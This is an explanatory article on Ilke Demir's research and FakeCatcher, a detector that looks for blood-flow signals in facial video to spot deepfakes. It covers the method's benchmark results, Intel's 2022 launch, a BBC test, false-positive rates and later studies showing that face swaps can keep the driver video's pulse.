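# Ilke Demir on deepfake detection, FakeCatcher and content provenance

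## Demir's career before deepfakes, and how a camera can see a pulse

Ilke Demir is a computer scientist best known for FakeCatcher, a program that looks for traces of blood flow in videos of faces to tell real footage from deepfakes. Deepfakes are videos, images or recordings in which machine learning has synthesised or altered a real person's face, voice or actions. Demir led the work at Intel Labs, the chipmaker's research arm, and later left to found Cauth AI, which is "building responsible AI platforms for the future of content", according to her speaker biography at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Many detectors of the late 2010s learned to spot the flaws of one particular generator (the model or program that produced a deepfake). Demir and her co-authors instead looked for something in real footage that, they argued, fakes lose.

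### From city models to filmed people

Demir spent most of a decade working on 3D shapes, maps and film before she published on deepfakes. According to her biography at TechCamp, a US government training programme, she studied computer engineering at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, then took a master's and a doctorate at Purdue University under Daniel Aliaga. Her dissertation, *A Generalized Proceduralization Framework for Urban Models*, addresses a shortage of 3D city models. Filmmakers, game developers and city planners wanted models of whole cities, but these are slow and expensive to build by hand. A procedural model instead stores rules, such as "this window, six times across, on each of ten floors", and a computer draws the building from them. Writing these rules takes coding and expertise, so Demir proposed recovering them automatically from existing 3D models, which she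 called proceduralization.

In *Proceduralization of Urban Models* (2015), she tried the method on parts of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Her software cuts each building into components, describes each component with eleven numbers for its geometry and appearance, and groups similar ones. It then looks for types of component that recur close together in a consistent arrangement and records these arrangements as a context-free grammar, a set of rules in which each symbol expands into further symbols until only building parts remain. Geometry and texture data shrank by a factor of 2 to 21. The grammar can also produce new cities. Demir used the New York grammar to fill the letters "GHC" with new blocks in that city's style.

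According to a longer biography at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the dissertation "established a novel research field" and earned her the Bilsland Dissertation Fellowship. The first claim is generous, since Demir's own 2015 paper cites a 2010 article on inverse procedural modelling, the same general problem.

Demir next went to Facebook as a postdoctoral researcher with Ramesh Raskar of MIT, and turned from buildings to roads. *Robocodes* (Demir, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) proposed generating street addresses from satellite images for the 4 billion people who, according to a figure it cited from the United Nations, had none. A year later, *Generative Street Addresses from Satellite Imagery* (Demir, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) described a fuller system. It used a neural network trained to mark the road pixels in a satellite image, split the resulting road map into regions, and named every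 region, road and plot by rule. The address 38K WB14, for example, belongs to a house in a region west of the city centre (W) and close to it (B), on that region's road number 14. The house is about 190 metres along the road (38 steps of five metres) and 55 metres back from it (K is the eleventh letter, so 11 steps of five metres).

The network found only 57.2% of the road pixels, so the team joined up broken roads afterwards and used OpenStreetMap, a free public map, where it had coverage. It is less clear how much the addresses help people get around. Demir and colleagues reported that travel times fell by 60% on average, but *Addressing the Invisible* (2018), a later paper on generated addresses, reported a saving of 21.7%, or about 52 seconds, in its treasure-hunt tests.

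Road-finding of this kind needs labelled images. In *DeepGlobe 2018*, Demir, Koperski and colleagues (2018) assembled three sets, each with a public competition. Entrants had to trace roads in Thailand, Indonesia and India, outline buildings in Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum, or sort mostly rural land into classes such as farmland, forest and water. More than 950 people had registered by mid-May 2018. The organisers scored each road entry by dividing the number of pixels that both it and the true map marked as road by the number that either marked. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure because roads covered only about 4% of the test pixels, so a blank map would have scored about 96%.

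Demir's work in film brought her closer to faces. According to her Oak Ridge biography, she did technical work at Pixar on *Finding Dory*, *Coco* and *Toy Story 4*. At Intel, she did research for Intel Studios, a Los Angeles stage for volumetric capture, in which people are filmed from all sides at once to build moving 3D models. Intel's *Huge Geodesic Dome is World's Largest 360-Degree Movie Set* (2018) describes a 10,000-square-foot dome with 96 cameras. Demir's *The Future of Immersive Filmmaking*, for a 2020 conference talk, describes 100 higher-resolution cameras that together produced 270 gigabytes of raw images a second. The studio's software corrected every frame for differences in lens, lighting and colour between cameras, then divided the stage's known volume into small cells to build a cloud of coloured points for each instant.

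The stage also helps explain why Intel took an interest in pulses. Intel Studios hoped to work backwards from the FakeCatcher data to give its digital people the biological signs of a real heartbeat, according to *Best way to detect 'deepfake' videos?*, a news article from Binghamton University, where Demir's two FakeCatcher co-authors worked.

### How a face swap copies its driver

A face swap starts from a driver video, a real recording whose head movements and expressions the deepfake copies. If someone replaces an actor's face with a politician's so that the politician appears to give the actor's speech, the actor's original recording is the driver video.

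The classic method uses an autoencoder with two decoders, according to *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts, an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that code. The person making the swap trains one encoder on both people's faces and a separate decoder for each person. Because both people share the encoder, its code captures what their pictures have in common, such as head pose, expression and lighting, while each decoder learns how one person looks. The program then encodes each frame of the actor and feeds the code to the politician's decoder, which produces the politician's face with the actor's pose and expression. The program blends that face into the original frame.

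Later generators produce better pictures. Some add adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the output from real photographs and the first adjusts until the second fails. Others use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Some methods keep the person's identity and change only the performance. *FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) describes one of these, Face2Face, which reconstructs the target's face from video and warps it in real time to match someone else's expressions.

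This training rewards a face that looks right, whether or not it has a pulse, and the colour change from a heartbeat is too faint to see. Redrawing the face frame by frame may therefore scramble the rhythm, or the rhythm may carry over from the driver along with the lighting and expression. Ciftci and colleagues built FakeCatcher on the first possibility, asserting that biological signals "are neither spatially nor temporally preserved in fake content".

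### Reading a pulse from video

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the small vessels of the skin, so the skin reflects slightly less light until the blood drains. Photoplethysmography (PPG), which dates from the 1930s, measures that change. The clip that a nurse puts on a fingertip and the heart-rate sensor in a smartwatch both use PPG. They touch the skin and shine their own light into it. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates blood flow from a distance, using the small colour changes that an ordinary camera records in skin.

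Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008), in *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, showed that daylight, room lighting and a camera costing less than $200 were enough to detect a pulse. They filmed volunteers from a metre or two away and chose a patch of skin, such as the forehead. They then averaged the pixel values in the patch for each frame, which reduced the film to a series of numbers, one per frame.

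Averaging makes the pulse visible because every pixel carries the same faint rhythm, while the random camera noise varies from pixel to pixel and largely cancels. If the noise is independent between pixels, it shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging a patch of 10,000 pixels leaves a hundredth of the noise of one. The next steps are to subtract the slow drift, discard frequencies outside the range of human heart rates, and find the strongest frequency left. The Fraunhofer researchers keep the band from 0.7 to 3 Hz, or 42 to 180 beats a minute.

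Verkruysse and colleagues compared their readings with those of a commercial pressure cuff and found excellent agreement. After one volunteer did 50 knee bends and sat down, the camera tracked the pulse as it slowed from about 102 to 66 beats a minute over two minutes. They also had to rule out the possibility that the signal came from the head rocking slightly with each beat. Rocking would have produced a signal at the edges of the patch, where light and dark areas slide past each other, but a single pixel showed the beat as strongly as the whole patch did, only with more noise.

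A colour camera records red, green and blue separately. *Photoplethysmography for demarcation of cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma*, a paper on skin cancer, explains that green carries the strongest pulse because haemoglobin, the pigment in blood, absorbs green light better than red, and green light reaches deeper into the skin than blue. Ciftci and colleagues valued the green-channel signal, which uses that channel alone, for its resistance to compression, the discarding of detail that makes video files smaller. It probably resists compression because common video formats store brightness in finer detail than colour, and green contributes most to brightness. The signal's weakness is that the green value also changes with the lighting, such as when a cloud passes or the speaker turns towards a lamp.

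The chrominance signal avoids this problem by comparing colour channels. When each channel is divided by its own average, a lamp that dims by 2% lowers red, green and blue all by 2%, so the difference between any two stays at zero. A heartbeat lowers green more than red, so the difference changes. *Robust Pulse Rate From Chrominance-Based rPPG* (de Haan and Jeanne, 2013) developed pulse measures based on colour differences, starting from an analysis of what happens when the subject moves. Ciftci and colleagues used both signals in FakeCatcher, and chose the chrominance signal for its resistance to changes in illumination. However, it relies on fine colour differences, which compression tends to blur.

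A short video clip captures only a few heartbeats. Ciftci and colleagues often cut their videos into segments of 128 frames, which last about 4.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A heart beating 72 times a minute, or 1.2 times a second (1.2 Hz), beats about five times in that period, with 25 frames to each beat.

Five beats are enough to show a rhythm but too few to measure its rate precisely. In a 4.3-second clip, two frequencies blur together unless they are about 1 / 4.3 = 0.23 Hz apart, or 14 beats a minute, so a plain frequency analysis would struggle to tell a pulse of 72 from one of 80. The Fraunhofer researchers compared pulse estimates from windows of different lengths with a reference pulse. The spread of the errors (the standard deviation) was 1.39 beats a minute with ten seconds of video and 4.15 with five. FakeCatcher can tolerate some of this error because it compares the rhythm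 in different parts of the face and does not need the exact rate.

Noise is a more serious problem. When a shaky camera or uneven light obscures a real person's pulse, a pulse-based detector is likely to label the real video fake, which is called a false positive. In an early version of FakeCatcher, false positives were more common than false negatives (fake videos labeled real), and Ciftci and colleagues found camera movement, motion and uneven lighting in the real videos that were labeled fake.

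Accuracy alone can hide such errors, just as a blank map would have scored well at finding roads. Celeb-DF, one of the collections that Ciftci and colleagues used, contains 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes. A detector that called every video fake would be 90.5% accurate on this collection while misclassifying all 590 real videos.

Some checks use provenance, a record of where a piece of media came from and how people have edited it, instead of the pixels. They are of little use when a file has no such record.

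## FakeCatcher and the detectors that followed it, 2019 to 2022

Ciftci, Demir and Yin first posted the FakeCatcher paper in January 2019. Schneider (2020) dated its journal publication to July 2020 in *Subtle Effects of Blood Circulation Can Be Used to Detect Deep Fakes*. The three researchers tested the detector on fakes from generators of that period or earlier, so its scores don't measure how well it detects fakes from newer ones.

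Ciftci and colleagues explained their premise by comparing real video to banknotes. A real note carries a special mark that counterfeiters cannot copy because they do not know the process behind it. Real video likewise carries marks left by physics and biology, including the pulse in a face, which generators had not learned to reproduce. Just as a cashier who knows the mark can reject a forgery without knowing who printed it, a detector that checks for the pulse should be able to reject a deepfake from any generator.

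Demir told Binghamton University that in deepfakes "there is no consistency for heartbeats and there is no pulse information". FakeCatcher relies on the inconsistency, checking whether the colour changes agree across the face and stay regular over time.

### Picking the real video out of a pair

The team began by extracting a green-channel signal and a chrominance signal from each of three patches of skin on the left cheek, the right cheek and the middle of the face, six signals in all. In their first test, an easy one, they tried to tell which video in an unlabeled pair was real and which was its deepfake counterpart. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

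FakeCatcher used 150 pairs of real and fake videos from FaceForensics, a research collection whose fakes all come from one generator, Face2Face. A threshold on simple statistics, such as a signal's average and spread, gave 65% accuracy. Measuring how much the signals changed from one frame to the next gave 75.69%.

The team got its best results by comparing parts of the face with each other using the cross power spectrum, which measures how strongly two signals vary together at each frequency. If the left cheek and the middle of the face both dim 1.2 times a second, their cross spectrum has a peak at 1.2 Hz. If they dim at different rates, there is no shared peak. The team computed the spectrum for each pairing of the three chrominance signals, on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the results. With ten-second segments, the real video had the more coherent signals in 99.39% of pairs of real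 and fake videos.

That figure probably overstates the method's performance a little, because the team chose the formula after trying several on the same pairs. The formula scored 95.06% on all of FaceForensics and 83.55% on videos the team collected from the web.

### Judging one video at a time

Someone checking a suspicious video rarely has a matching real or fake version to compare it with. The lighting, camera and person are much the same in a matched pair, so a difference in the signals probably comes from the generator. With a single video, a weak signal could mean a fake face or a dim room. Ciftci and colleagues found no fixed threshold that reliably separated real videos from fake ones. When they gave a classifier the average and maximum of the cross spectra, the measure that had scored nearly perfectly on pairs, it classified only 68.93% of segments correctly.

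The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The team tested different signals and measures in more than 70 experiments, some of them from research on radio signals and heartbeat recordings. They settled on 126 numbers per segment, including the spread of each signal, its entropy (a measure of disorder) and the count of narrow peaks in its spectrum. The SVM classified 75% of FaceForensics segments correctly using these numbers.

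Whole videos are easier to classify than single segments because one misclassified segment need not decide the verdict. The team's best SVM accuracy on whole videos was 82.55%, from a slightly different set-up that used 108 numbers and segments of 128 frames. That set-up classified 77.5% of segments correctly.

### PPG maps

Movement and uneven light tend to spoil the signal in only part of a face, so the team reasoned that more patches would help. They divided the middle of the face into small triangles and used these to warp it into a rectangle, where each spot on the skin stayed in the same place as the head turned. They then cut the rectangle into 32 equal patches and extracted a chrominance signal from each.

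The result is a PPG map, a greyscale image with 32 rows, one for each patch, and 128 columns, one for each frame. Each cell's brightness shows the value of the signal in that patch and frame. Blood reaches all the patches of a real face at almost the same time, so the rows should brighten and darken together, forming vertical stripes. If the patches flicker independently, the map should look more like static.

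This turned the problem into image recognition, which convolutional neural networks do well. These networks slide small filters across an image and learn which local patterns matter. FakeCatcher's network was small for its time, with three convolutional layers followed by two layers that combine the filters' output into a probability. It classified 90.66% of FaceForensics videos correctly. The team then added 32 more rows for the patches' power spectra, which show how strongly each patch's signal varies at each frequency. This raised accuracy to 96% on FaceForensics and from 82.69% to 91.07% on the web videos.

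The last step combines the results for a video's segments into one verdict. Suppose the network gives five segments a 90%, 90%, 45%, 40% and 40% chance of being fake. A majority vote would classify the video as real by three to two, but the average is 61%, which points to a fake. The team started with majority voting and switched to using the probabilities so that unclear segments would count for less.

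### How well it scored, and how well that carried over

The web videos make up the Deep Fakes Dataset, which Ciftci and colleagues assembled because FaceForensics was too clean to show how well the detector would work on other videos. It holds 142 videos, 32 minutes in all, from news articles, other media and research presentations. They vary in resolution, compression, lighting and make-up, and most of the generators that made the fakes are unknown. The team looked for the original footage of each fake and, if they could not find it, added a similar real video, such as a genuine award speech to match a fake one.

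The team also used Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++, a successor to FaceForensics with fakes from four generators (Face2Face, FaceSwap, Deepfakes and NeuralTextures). The table gives FakeCatcher's accuracy on whole videos, first when the training and test videos came from the same collection and then when they came from different ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics | FaceForensics | 96% |
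| FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | 94.65% |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 91.50% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | Deep Fakes Dataset | 91.07% |
| FaceForensics | Deep Fakes Dataset | 67.61% |
| Celeb-DF | Deep Fakes Dataset | 82.39% |
| FaceForensics++ | Deep Fakes Dataset | 84.51% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | FaceForensics | 86.34% |
| FaceForensics++ without NeuralTextures | NeuralTextures | 81.25% |

The 91.07% accuracy on the Deep Fakes Dataset is based on a small test set. The team held back 40% of the collection for testing, or about 57 videos, so each video changes the result by nearly two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size runs from roughly 81% to 96%.

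The Celeb-DF score of 91.50% should be compared with the 65.6% that a detector would get by calling every video in the official test set fake. That set has 178 real videos and 340 fakes, according to *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?* (Demir and Çiftçi, 2021; Çiftçi is the Turkish spelling of Ciftci). Calling everything fake would score 90.5% on the whole collection, but against the test set's lower baseline, 91.50% is a real achievement. The score did depend on image quality. Light blurring barely changed it, but the heaviest blur the team tried cut it to 65.44%, no better than calling everything fake.

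The transfer results cast doubt on the paper's boldest claim, that FakeCatcher works "independent of the generator, content, resolution, and quality of the video". After training on FaceForensics, it classified 67.61% of the Deep Fakes Dataset correctly, or 96 of 142 videos, while guessing would get about 71. The choice of fakes in training should have mattered much less if the network had learned only what a real pulse looks like.

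Unlike a cashier who knows a banknote's mark and doesn't need to study forgeries, FakeCatcher's network learns from labelled examples of real and fake videos. It can learn to rely on any difference between them, whether that is the pulse in the real videos or the particular disturbance that Face2Face leaves in the fake ones.

Ciftci and colleagues concluded that the detector learns more from small, varied datasets than from large ones with a single source. Replacing FaceForensics with FaceForensics++ in training raised accuracy on the Deep Fakes Dataset by 16.9 points. The number of generators cannot fully explain this gain, because Celeb-DF, like FaceForensics, has only one and transferred almost as well as FaceForensics++. Variety in the people, lighting and cameras may also matter.

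A cleaner test leaves one generator out of training and keeps everything else the same. With each left out in turn, FakeCatcher scored 95.25% on Face2Face, 96.25% on FaceSwap and 93.75% on Deepfakes, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general than one program's flaws. On NeuralTextures it scored 81.25%, compared with 89.12% when the team trained it on that generator's fakes. They attributed the drop to NeuralTextures being an "inherently different generative model". If so, the detector's accuracy does depend on how closely a generator resembles those in its training set.

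### Source detection: which generator made it?

Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020), in *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?*, used this dependence to identify which generator made a fake, a task known as source detection. Every generator leaves faint, systematic errors in its output. The researchers argued that these errors disturb the pulse signals in a way characteristic of each generator, which a network could learn to identify. Source detection would help investigators track a new tool as its output spreads.

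The input was close to FakeCatcher's PPG map, with 32 signals and their spectra, but the windows were 64 frames long and the classifier was VGG19, a much larger network built to recognise photographs. It sorted FaceForensics++ videos into five classes, one for each of the four generators and one for real videos. It got 93.39% right, where chance is 20%. NeuralTextures was again the hardest, at 81.9%. The abstract also gives 97.29% as the system's accuracy in detecting fakes, but in the results this figure is the share of real videos that the network recognised as real.

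The team then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the pulse signals, accuracy fell from 93.39% to 88.77%. Ciftci and colleagues presented the drop as confirmation that biological signals are crucial, but it is small for a crucial component. It may be even smaller, because the full system's five class scores average 91.6%, not 93.39%, and the paper does not explain the difference. On plain class averages, the pulse signals added less than three points.

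Most of what identifies a generator therefore seems to lie outside the pulse. The pulse mattered more for recognising real videos. Without the signals, the share of them that the network recognised fell from 97.3% to 87.2%. This makes sense if the generators' errors reveal the fakes and the pulse helps to confirm the real faces. However, the paper does not specify what the network received in place of the signals. It was probably not ordinary pictures of faces, because the same network scored only 76.67% with those. If it was the unprocessed colour of the same 32 patches, some of the pulse would still have been present, and the test would understate the pulse's value.

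The effect of window length is another reason to doubt that the network was detecting heartbeats. The network was most accurate with 64 frames, about two seconds of video, which contain two or three beats. Accuracy fell to 84.93% with 128 frames and 73.75% with 512. A pulse is easier to measure over a longer window, so a network that relied on the pulse might have improved. The researchers attributed the drop to extra noise in longer windows. Longer windows also leave fewer training examples, so the result is suggestive at most.

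Testing FakeCatcher on the background behind the speaker could have helped to settle whether it reads a pulse, since a detector that does should fail there. Ciftci and colleagues did not run their detector on whole frames because, they said, the background contains no biological signal. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq (2026) later ran such a test on simpler detectors of the same type, but not on FakeCatcher, and found that colour traces from the background identified fully synthesised videos just as well as traces from the face. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) points out that many of the usual video collections cannot settle the question either, because they lack a measured pulse to compare with the extracted signal. In 2020, Ciftci, Demir and Yin had planned to build a collection that included one.

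The source-detection network also can only identify generators it was trained on, a weakness that matters more for catching fakes than for naming their makers. When the team tested it on fakes from Celeb-DF and from UADFV, a small older collection, it tended to classify them as real. The team described "real" as the chaotic class, where the network puts any video without a familiar signature. This keeps real videos with a poor signal from being flagged as fake, but it also lets fakes from new generators pass as real. Adding a generator is simple, though. After the team retrained the network with 1,000 Celeb-DF fakes as a sixth class, it correctly classified 92.17% of that generator's videos and 93.69% of all videos.

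### Gaze

Detecting a pulse requires visible, well-lit skin, and heavy make-up can spoil the signal. Demir and Ciftci next tried to detect fakes from the eyes. A person's eyes normally point at the same spot, move together, and have irises that match in colour and size. A generator that only has to produce a convincing face may get each eye roughly right without coordinating the two.

Demir and Çiftçi measured the colour and area of the irises and pupils and the distance between the eyes. They also drew a line of sight from each pupil and calculated where the two lines converged. In a real video the lines should nearly meet at a point in front of the face, but in a fake they may miss each other. The researchers tracked 40 such measurements over 32 frames, added their frequency spectra, and trained a small network on the result. It scored 92.48% on FaceForensics++, 88.35% on Celeb-DF, 80%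 on the Deep Fakes Dataset and 99.27% on DeeperForensics, a collection filmed under controlled conditions.

The method cannot work on a fake that keeps the original eyes. Face2Face and NeuralTextures both keep them, and accuracy on these two generators was between 57% and 60%, not far above chance. The 92.48% accuracy for all of FaceForensics++ is therefore puzzling, since these are two of its four generators and the four separate scores average only about 75%. Accuracy also fell when a network was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. A network that Demir and Çiftçi trained on DeeperForensics scored 73.68% on Celeb-DF, and one trained on Celeb-DF scored 80.72% on DeeperForensics.

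FakeCatcher was more accurate than the gaze detector on the same test videos, by 11 points on the Deep Fakes Dataset and by two to four on two generators in FaceForensics++. The gaze detector is still useful because it fails on different videos. Demir and Çiftçi showed a fake that fooled FakeCatcher with smooth skin signals but had mismatched eyes. They also showed a real person in heavy make-up whom FakeCatcher labelled fake and the gaze detector labelled real. They proposed combining detectors that rely on separate cues. They also tested an older detector based on blinking, which scored between 54% and 67%, and concluded that generators had since learned to reproduce blinking.

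### Motion

A heartbeat also moves the head slightly. Ciftci, Demir and Yin had rejected this signal for FakeCatcher because it only works if the person keeps still. In *How Do Deepfakes Move?* (December 2022), Çiftçi and Demir returned to small movements, this time to capture the fine motion of facial muscles under the skin and what generators produce in its place.

They used motion magnification, a technique that exaggerates movements too small to see. In a real face, it enlarges muscle movements, which are local and coordinated. They argued that in a fake, the generator's frame-to-frame errors are larger than any such movement, so magnification mostly enlarges the errors, which differ from one generator to another. They took four samples of 16 frames from each video and magnified each sample in two ways, once with fixed mathematical filters and once with a trained neural network. A fairly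 simple network then classified the results. Its accuracy per sample was 85.61% with the filters alone, 91.54% with the trained network alone, and 95.92% with both.

On a version of FaceForensics++ with a fifth generator added, making six classes, the system identified the source of 97.17% of videos. The final version of the paper, Demir and Çiftçi (2024), raised this to 97.77% by averaging the four samples' predictions instead of taking a vote. On FakeAVCeleb, which has three generators, the system scored 94.03%. The researchers reported a lead of 4.08 points over their own pulse-based source detector, but that detector's score came from a slightly different test, with Celeb-DF as the sixth class.

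In the 2022 results, the system's weak point was real videos. It recognised only 91% of them, attributing about one in eleven to a generator, but it recognised nearly every fake from four of the five generators. Like the earlier source detector, it tends to classify unfamiliar material as real. To test how well the system generalised, Demir and Çiftçi ran it on the Deep Fakes Dataset, where it recognised 92.64% of the real videos. This is reassuring about false positives on unfamiliar footage, but it doesn't show whether the system would detect a fake from a generator it had never seen.

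Demir and Çiftçi also broke down the FakeAVCeleb results by gender and skin tone, using the collection's labels. Accuracy ranged from 84.21% for Asian women to 97.44% for American men. They suspected that generators reproduce some faces less faithfully than others, and left the question for later work. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 40 videos, which would mean six errors for Asian women and one for American men, too few to tell a real bias from chance.

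## Intel's launch of FakeCatcher and the outside tests, 2022 to 2025

In November 2022 Intel announced that it had "productized" FakeCatcher. The company called it the world's first real-time deepfake detector and said it was 96% accurate and returned results in milliseconds. The software ran on a server that users reached through a web page, and it could check up to 72 video streams at once on Intel's Xeon processors. Intel suggested that social media platforms could use it to stop people uploading harmful deepfakes, news organisations to avoid spreading manipulated videos, and nonprofit groups to offer detection to everyone.

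### Where the 96% came from

The announcement did not name a test set, but the figure matches FakeCatcher's score on FaceForensics, whose fakes all come from one generator, Face2Face. FakeCatcher had scored 91.07% on videos from the web, which are closer to what a newsroom receives.

The 96% is also a score for whole videos. On single segments of FaceForensics, Ciftci and colleagues reported 94.26%. This matters for a live system, which has to give results before it has seen the whole video. In a June 2023 interview with The Egyptian Gazette, Demir said the platform kept pace with video at 30 frames a second "after the first segment of 64 frames". The user therefore waits about two seconds for a first result, and "milliseconds" can only describe the processing after that. The published scores for FakeCatcher's PPG maps come from segments of 128 frames or more, so they don't show how accurate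 a 64-frame version would be.

Demir also told the newspaper that FakeCatcher had beaten seven of the world's leading deepfake detectors by more than 8%. This matches a comparison in the FakeCatcher paper, where the gap was 8.85 percentage points, or roughly five videos in a test set of about 57. But four of the seven detectors were general-purpose networks that Ciftci and colleagues had trained for the task, and the other three came from one earlier project on fake still images.

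It is unclear whether anyone bought FakeCatcher. In the same interview, Demir called it "currently ready for customers" and reported interest from potential users, but she spoke of deployment as still to come. Intel's *Trusted Media*, a research page, presents FakeCatcher as a demonstration, and Intel's *Certified Human* uses it to promote Xeon processors. Intel does not appear to have named a customer, published a price or announced a withdrawal. FakeCatcher was most likely a working system that Intel offered directly to organisations and never put on general sale.

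Another company has since offered consumers deepfake detection on Intel machines. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Norton's security software can automatically check YouTube videos on Intel PCs. Tarre (2026), in *Gen & Intel unveil on-device deepfake scam defence*, reported on a prototype that the security company Gen developed with Intel. It analyses both sound and picture on the user's device. It isn't clear that either the Norton software or the prototype uses anything from FakeCatcher.

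### The BBC test

In the summer of 2023, Intel let James Clayton try the system for the BBC article *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos*. He ran a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden through it. Some were real, and others were deepfakes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of the fakes were lip-synced, meaning their makers had altered only the mouth and voice in a real video.

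FakeCatcher caught every fake but one, but it labelled several real videos fake. The BBC noted that blood flow is harder to detect in a pixelated video. The system did not analyse sound, so it flagged some clips that a listener would have recognised as real from the voice.

With so few clips, FakeCatcher's good result on fakes means little unless it is considered alongside the poor result on real videos, because a program that called everything fake would also have caught all the fakes. Its success on lip-synced clips is also odd for a pulse detector, since much of the face is still original footage and should have kept its pulse. FakeCatcher may have detected a disturbance around the mouth, or it may have tended to label this kind of footage fake in general, and the test can't show which.

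Matt Groh, a deepfake researcher at Northwestern University, told the BBC that he didn't doubt Intel's figures, but did doubt "whether the stats are relevant to real world contexts". He and other researchers wanted to test the system independently. Intel pointed to its own "wild" test, which the BBC described as using 140 fake videos and their real counterparts, with a success rate of 91%. The test set was almost certainly the Deep Fakes Dataset, which contains 142 real and fake videos in total, about half as many as the BBC described.

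Responding to concerns about false positives, Demir said that verifying something as fake and warning that it may be fake are "weighted differently". The BBC took her to mean that the system errs on the side of caution, because missing a fake is worse than flagging some real videos.

### How many flagged videos would be fake?

Ciftci and colleagues had already published evidence of the same tendency. FakeCatcher was more accurate on fakes than on real videos in every dataset they used. The gap was widest on Celeb-DF, where FakeCatcher correctly classified 99.41% of the fakes but only 76.40% of the real videos. The test set had 340 fakes and 178 real videos, so it missed two fakes and wrongly flagged 42 real videos.

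They blamed movement and lighting, as they had for the early version. For Celeb-DF, they also blamed the training data, which contained far more fakes than real videos. Training a network mostly on fakes biases it toward labeling videos as fake. The imbalance also inflates overall accuracy. FakeCatcher scored 94.65% on FaceForensics++, which has four fakes for every real video, but would have scored 92.25% with equal numbers of each.

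The errors on real videos matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose a news organisation checks 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake. At the Celeb-DF rates, FakeCatcher would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag 23.6% of the 990 real videos, or about 234. Only about one in 24 of the flagged videos would be fake. The table repeats the calculation with the rates for other collections.

| Collection | Real videos classified correctly | Fakes classified correctly | Flags per 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake | Share of flags that are fakes |
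|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics | 94.24% | 97.75% | 67 | 15% |
| FaceForensics++ | 88.25% | 96.25% | 126 | 8% |
| Deep Fakes Dataset | 85.26% | 96.89% | 156 | 6% |
| Celeb-DF | 76.40% | 99.41% | 244 | 4% |

Even on the collection behind the 96% claim, about six flags in seven would be false alarms.

This supports part of Demir's reply. If a flag only calls for a closer look, the newsroom in the Celeb-DF example has to examine 244 videos instead of 1,000, and the other 756 contain almost no fakes. Flags are also more reliable when someone already has reason to be suspicious. If half of the 1,000 videos were fake, about 81% of the flagged ones would be fakes. Ciftci and colleagues argued similarly in the paper that automatic monitoring systems should err towards false positives, as long as these did not overwhelm the people doing the manual checks.

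But the argument depends on someone checking the result manually and having some other way to tell what is real. It doesn't fit Intel's suggestion that social media platforms could use FakeCatcher to prevent uploads, because for a user whose genuine video is blocked, the result is a decision rather than a warning. A warning can also do harm during an election, since a politician could cite it to dismiss an authentic recording.

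### Deepfakes that keep a pulse

The BBC test raised doubts about FakeCatcher's accuracy, and in April 2025 Clemens Seibold and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute challenged its premise. For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, they used a high-resolution camera to film twelve people talking, reading and chatting in an evenly lit studio. Some wore sensors that recorded their heartbeat.

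They then made 858 face swaps with an autoencoder trained separately for each pair of people, and 32 more with DeepFaceLive, a free program for swapping faces in real time. To estimate the pulse, they averaged the colour of the whole face, did the same for two patches of background, and subtracted the background's frequencies from the face's. In one recording, the background flickered at 150 cycles a minute while the person's heart beat at about 59. The heartbeat signal was twice as strong as the flicker in the original video, but the two were about equal in the deepfake. Without the subtraction, the researchers could easily have mistaken the flicker for the heartbeat.

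The deepfakes showed a pulse that came from the driver video. The median correlation between a deepfake's heart rate and its driver's was 0.55 for the autoencoder and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On average, the heart rate that the researchers extracted differed from the sensor reading by 1.80 beats a minute in genuine videos, 1.85 in the autoencoder's fakes and 3.24 in DeepFaceLive's. Nobody had programmed the generators to reproduce the pulse, which seems to carry over with the lighting.

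Fraunhofer HHI said in its press release *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025) that the heart rate patterns "matched exactly", which is too strong for a median correlation of 0.55. The pulse was also weaker in the fakes than in the originals. In older public fakes from FaceForensics++, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Demir and her co-authors may therefore have been largely right about the fakes they had in 2019, although the poor image quality of those videos makes a surviving pulse hard to detect.

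A later study, *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, suggests that face swaps keep part of the pulse in the video they alter, while motion transfers, which animate one person's face with another person's movements, destroy most of it. It describes 594 fakes of each type, all made from recordings of people wearing pulse sensors. The average error in estimating the original person's heart rate was 3.13 beats a minute for real videos, 5.70 for face swaps and 12.51 for motion transfers.

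### Does FakeCatcher need the pulse?

Seibold and colleagues also argued that pulse-based detectors may not rely on the pulse at all. Their best evidence came from the FakeCatcher paper, in which Ciftci and colleagues repeated their test of picking the real video out of a pair, using only some of the signal's frequencies at a time. They picked correctly 88.51% of the time with frequencies from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz, where most heart rates lie, and 94.92% of the time with frequencies from 4.68 to 15 Hz, almost as good as the 95.15% from the full range. A frequency of 4.68 Hz corresponds to 281 beats a minute (the Fraunhofer paper gives 180, apparently by mistake), far above any normal heart rate. A real pulse also leaves weaker traces at multiples of its basic rate, but these are unlikely to be more informative than the pulse itself.

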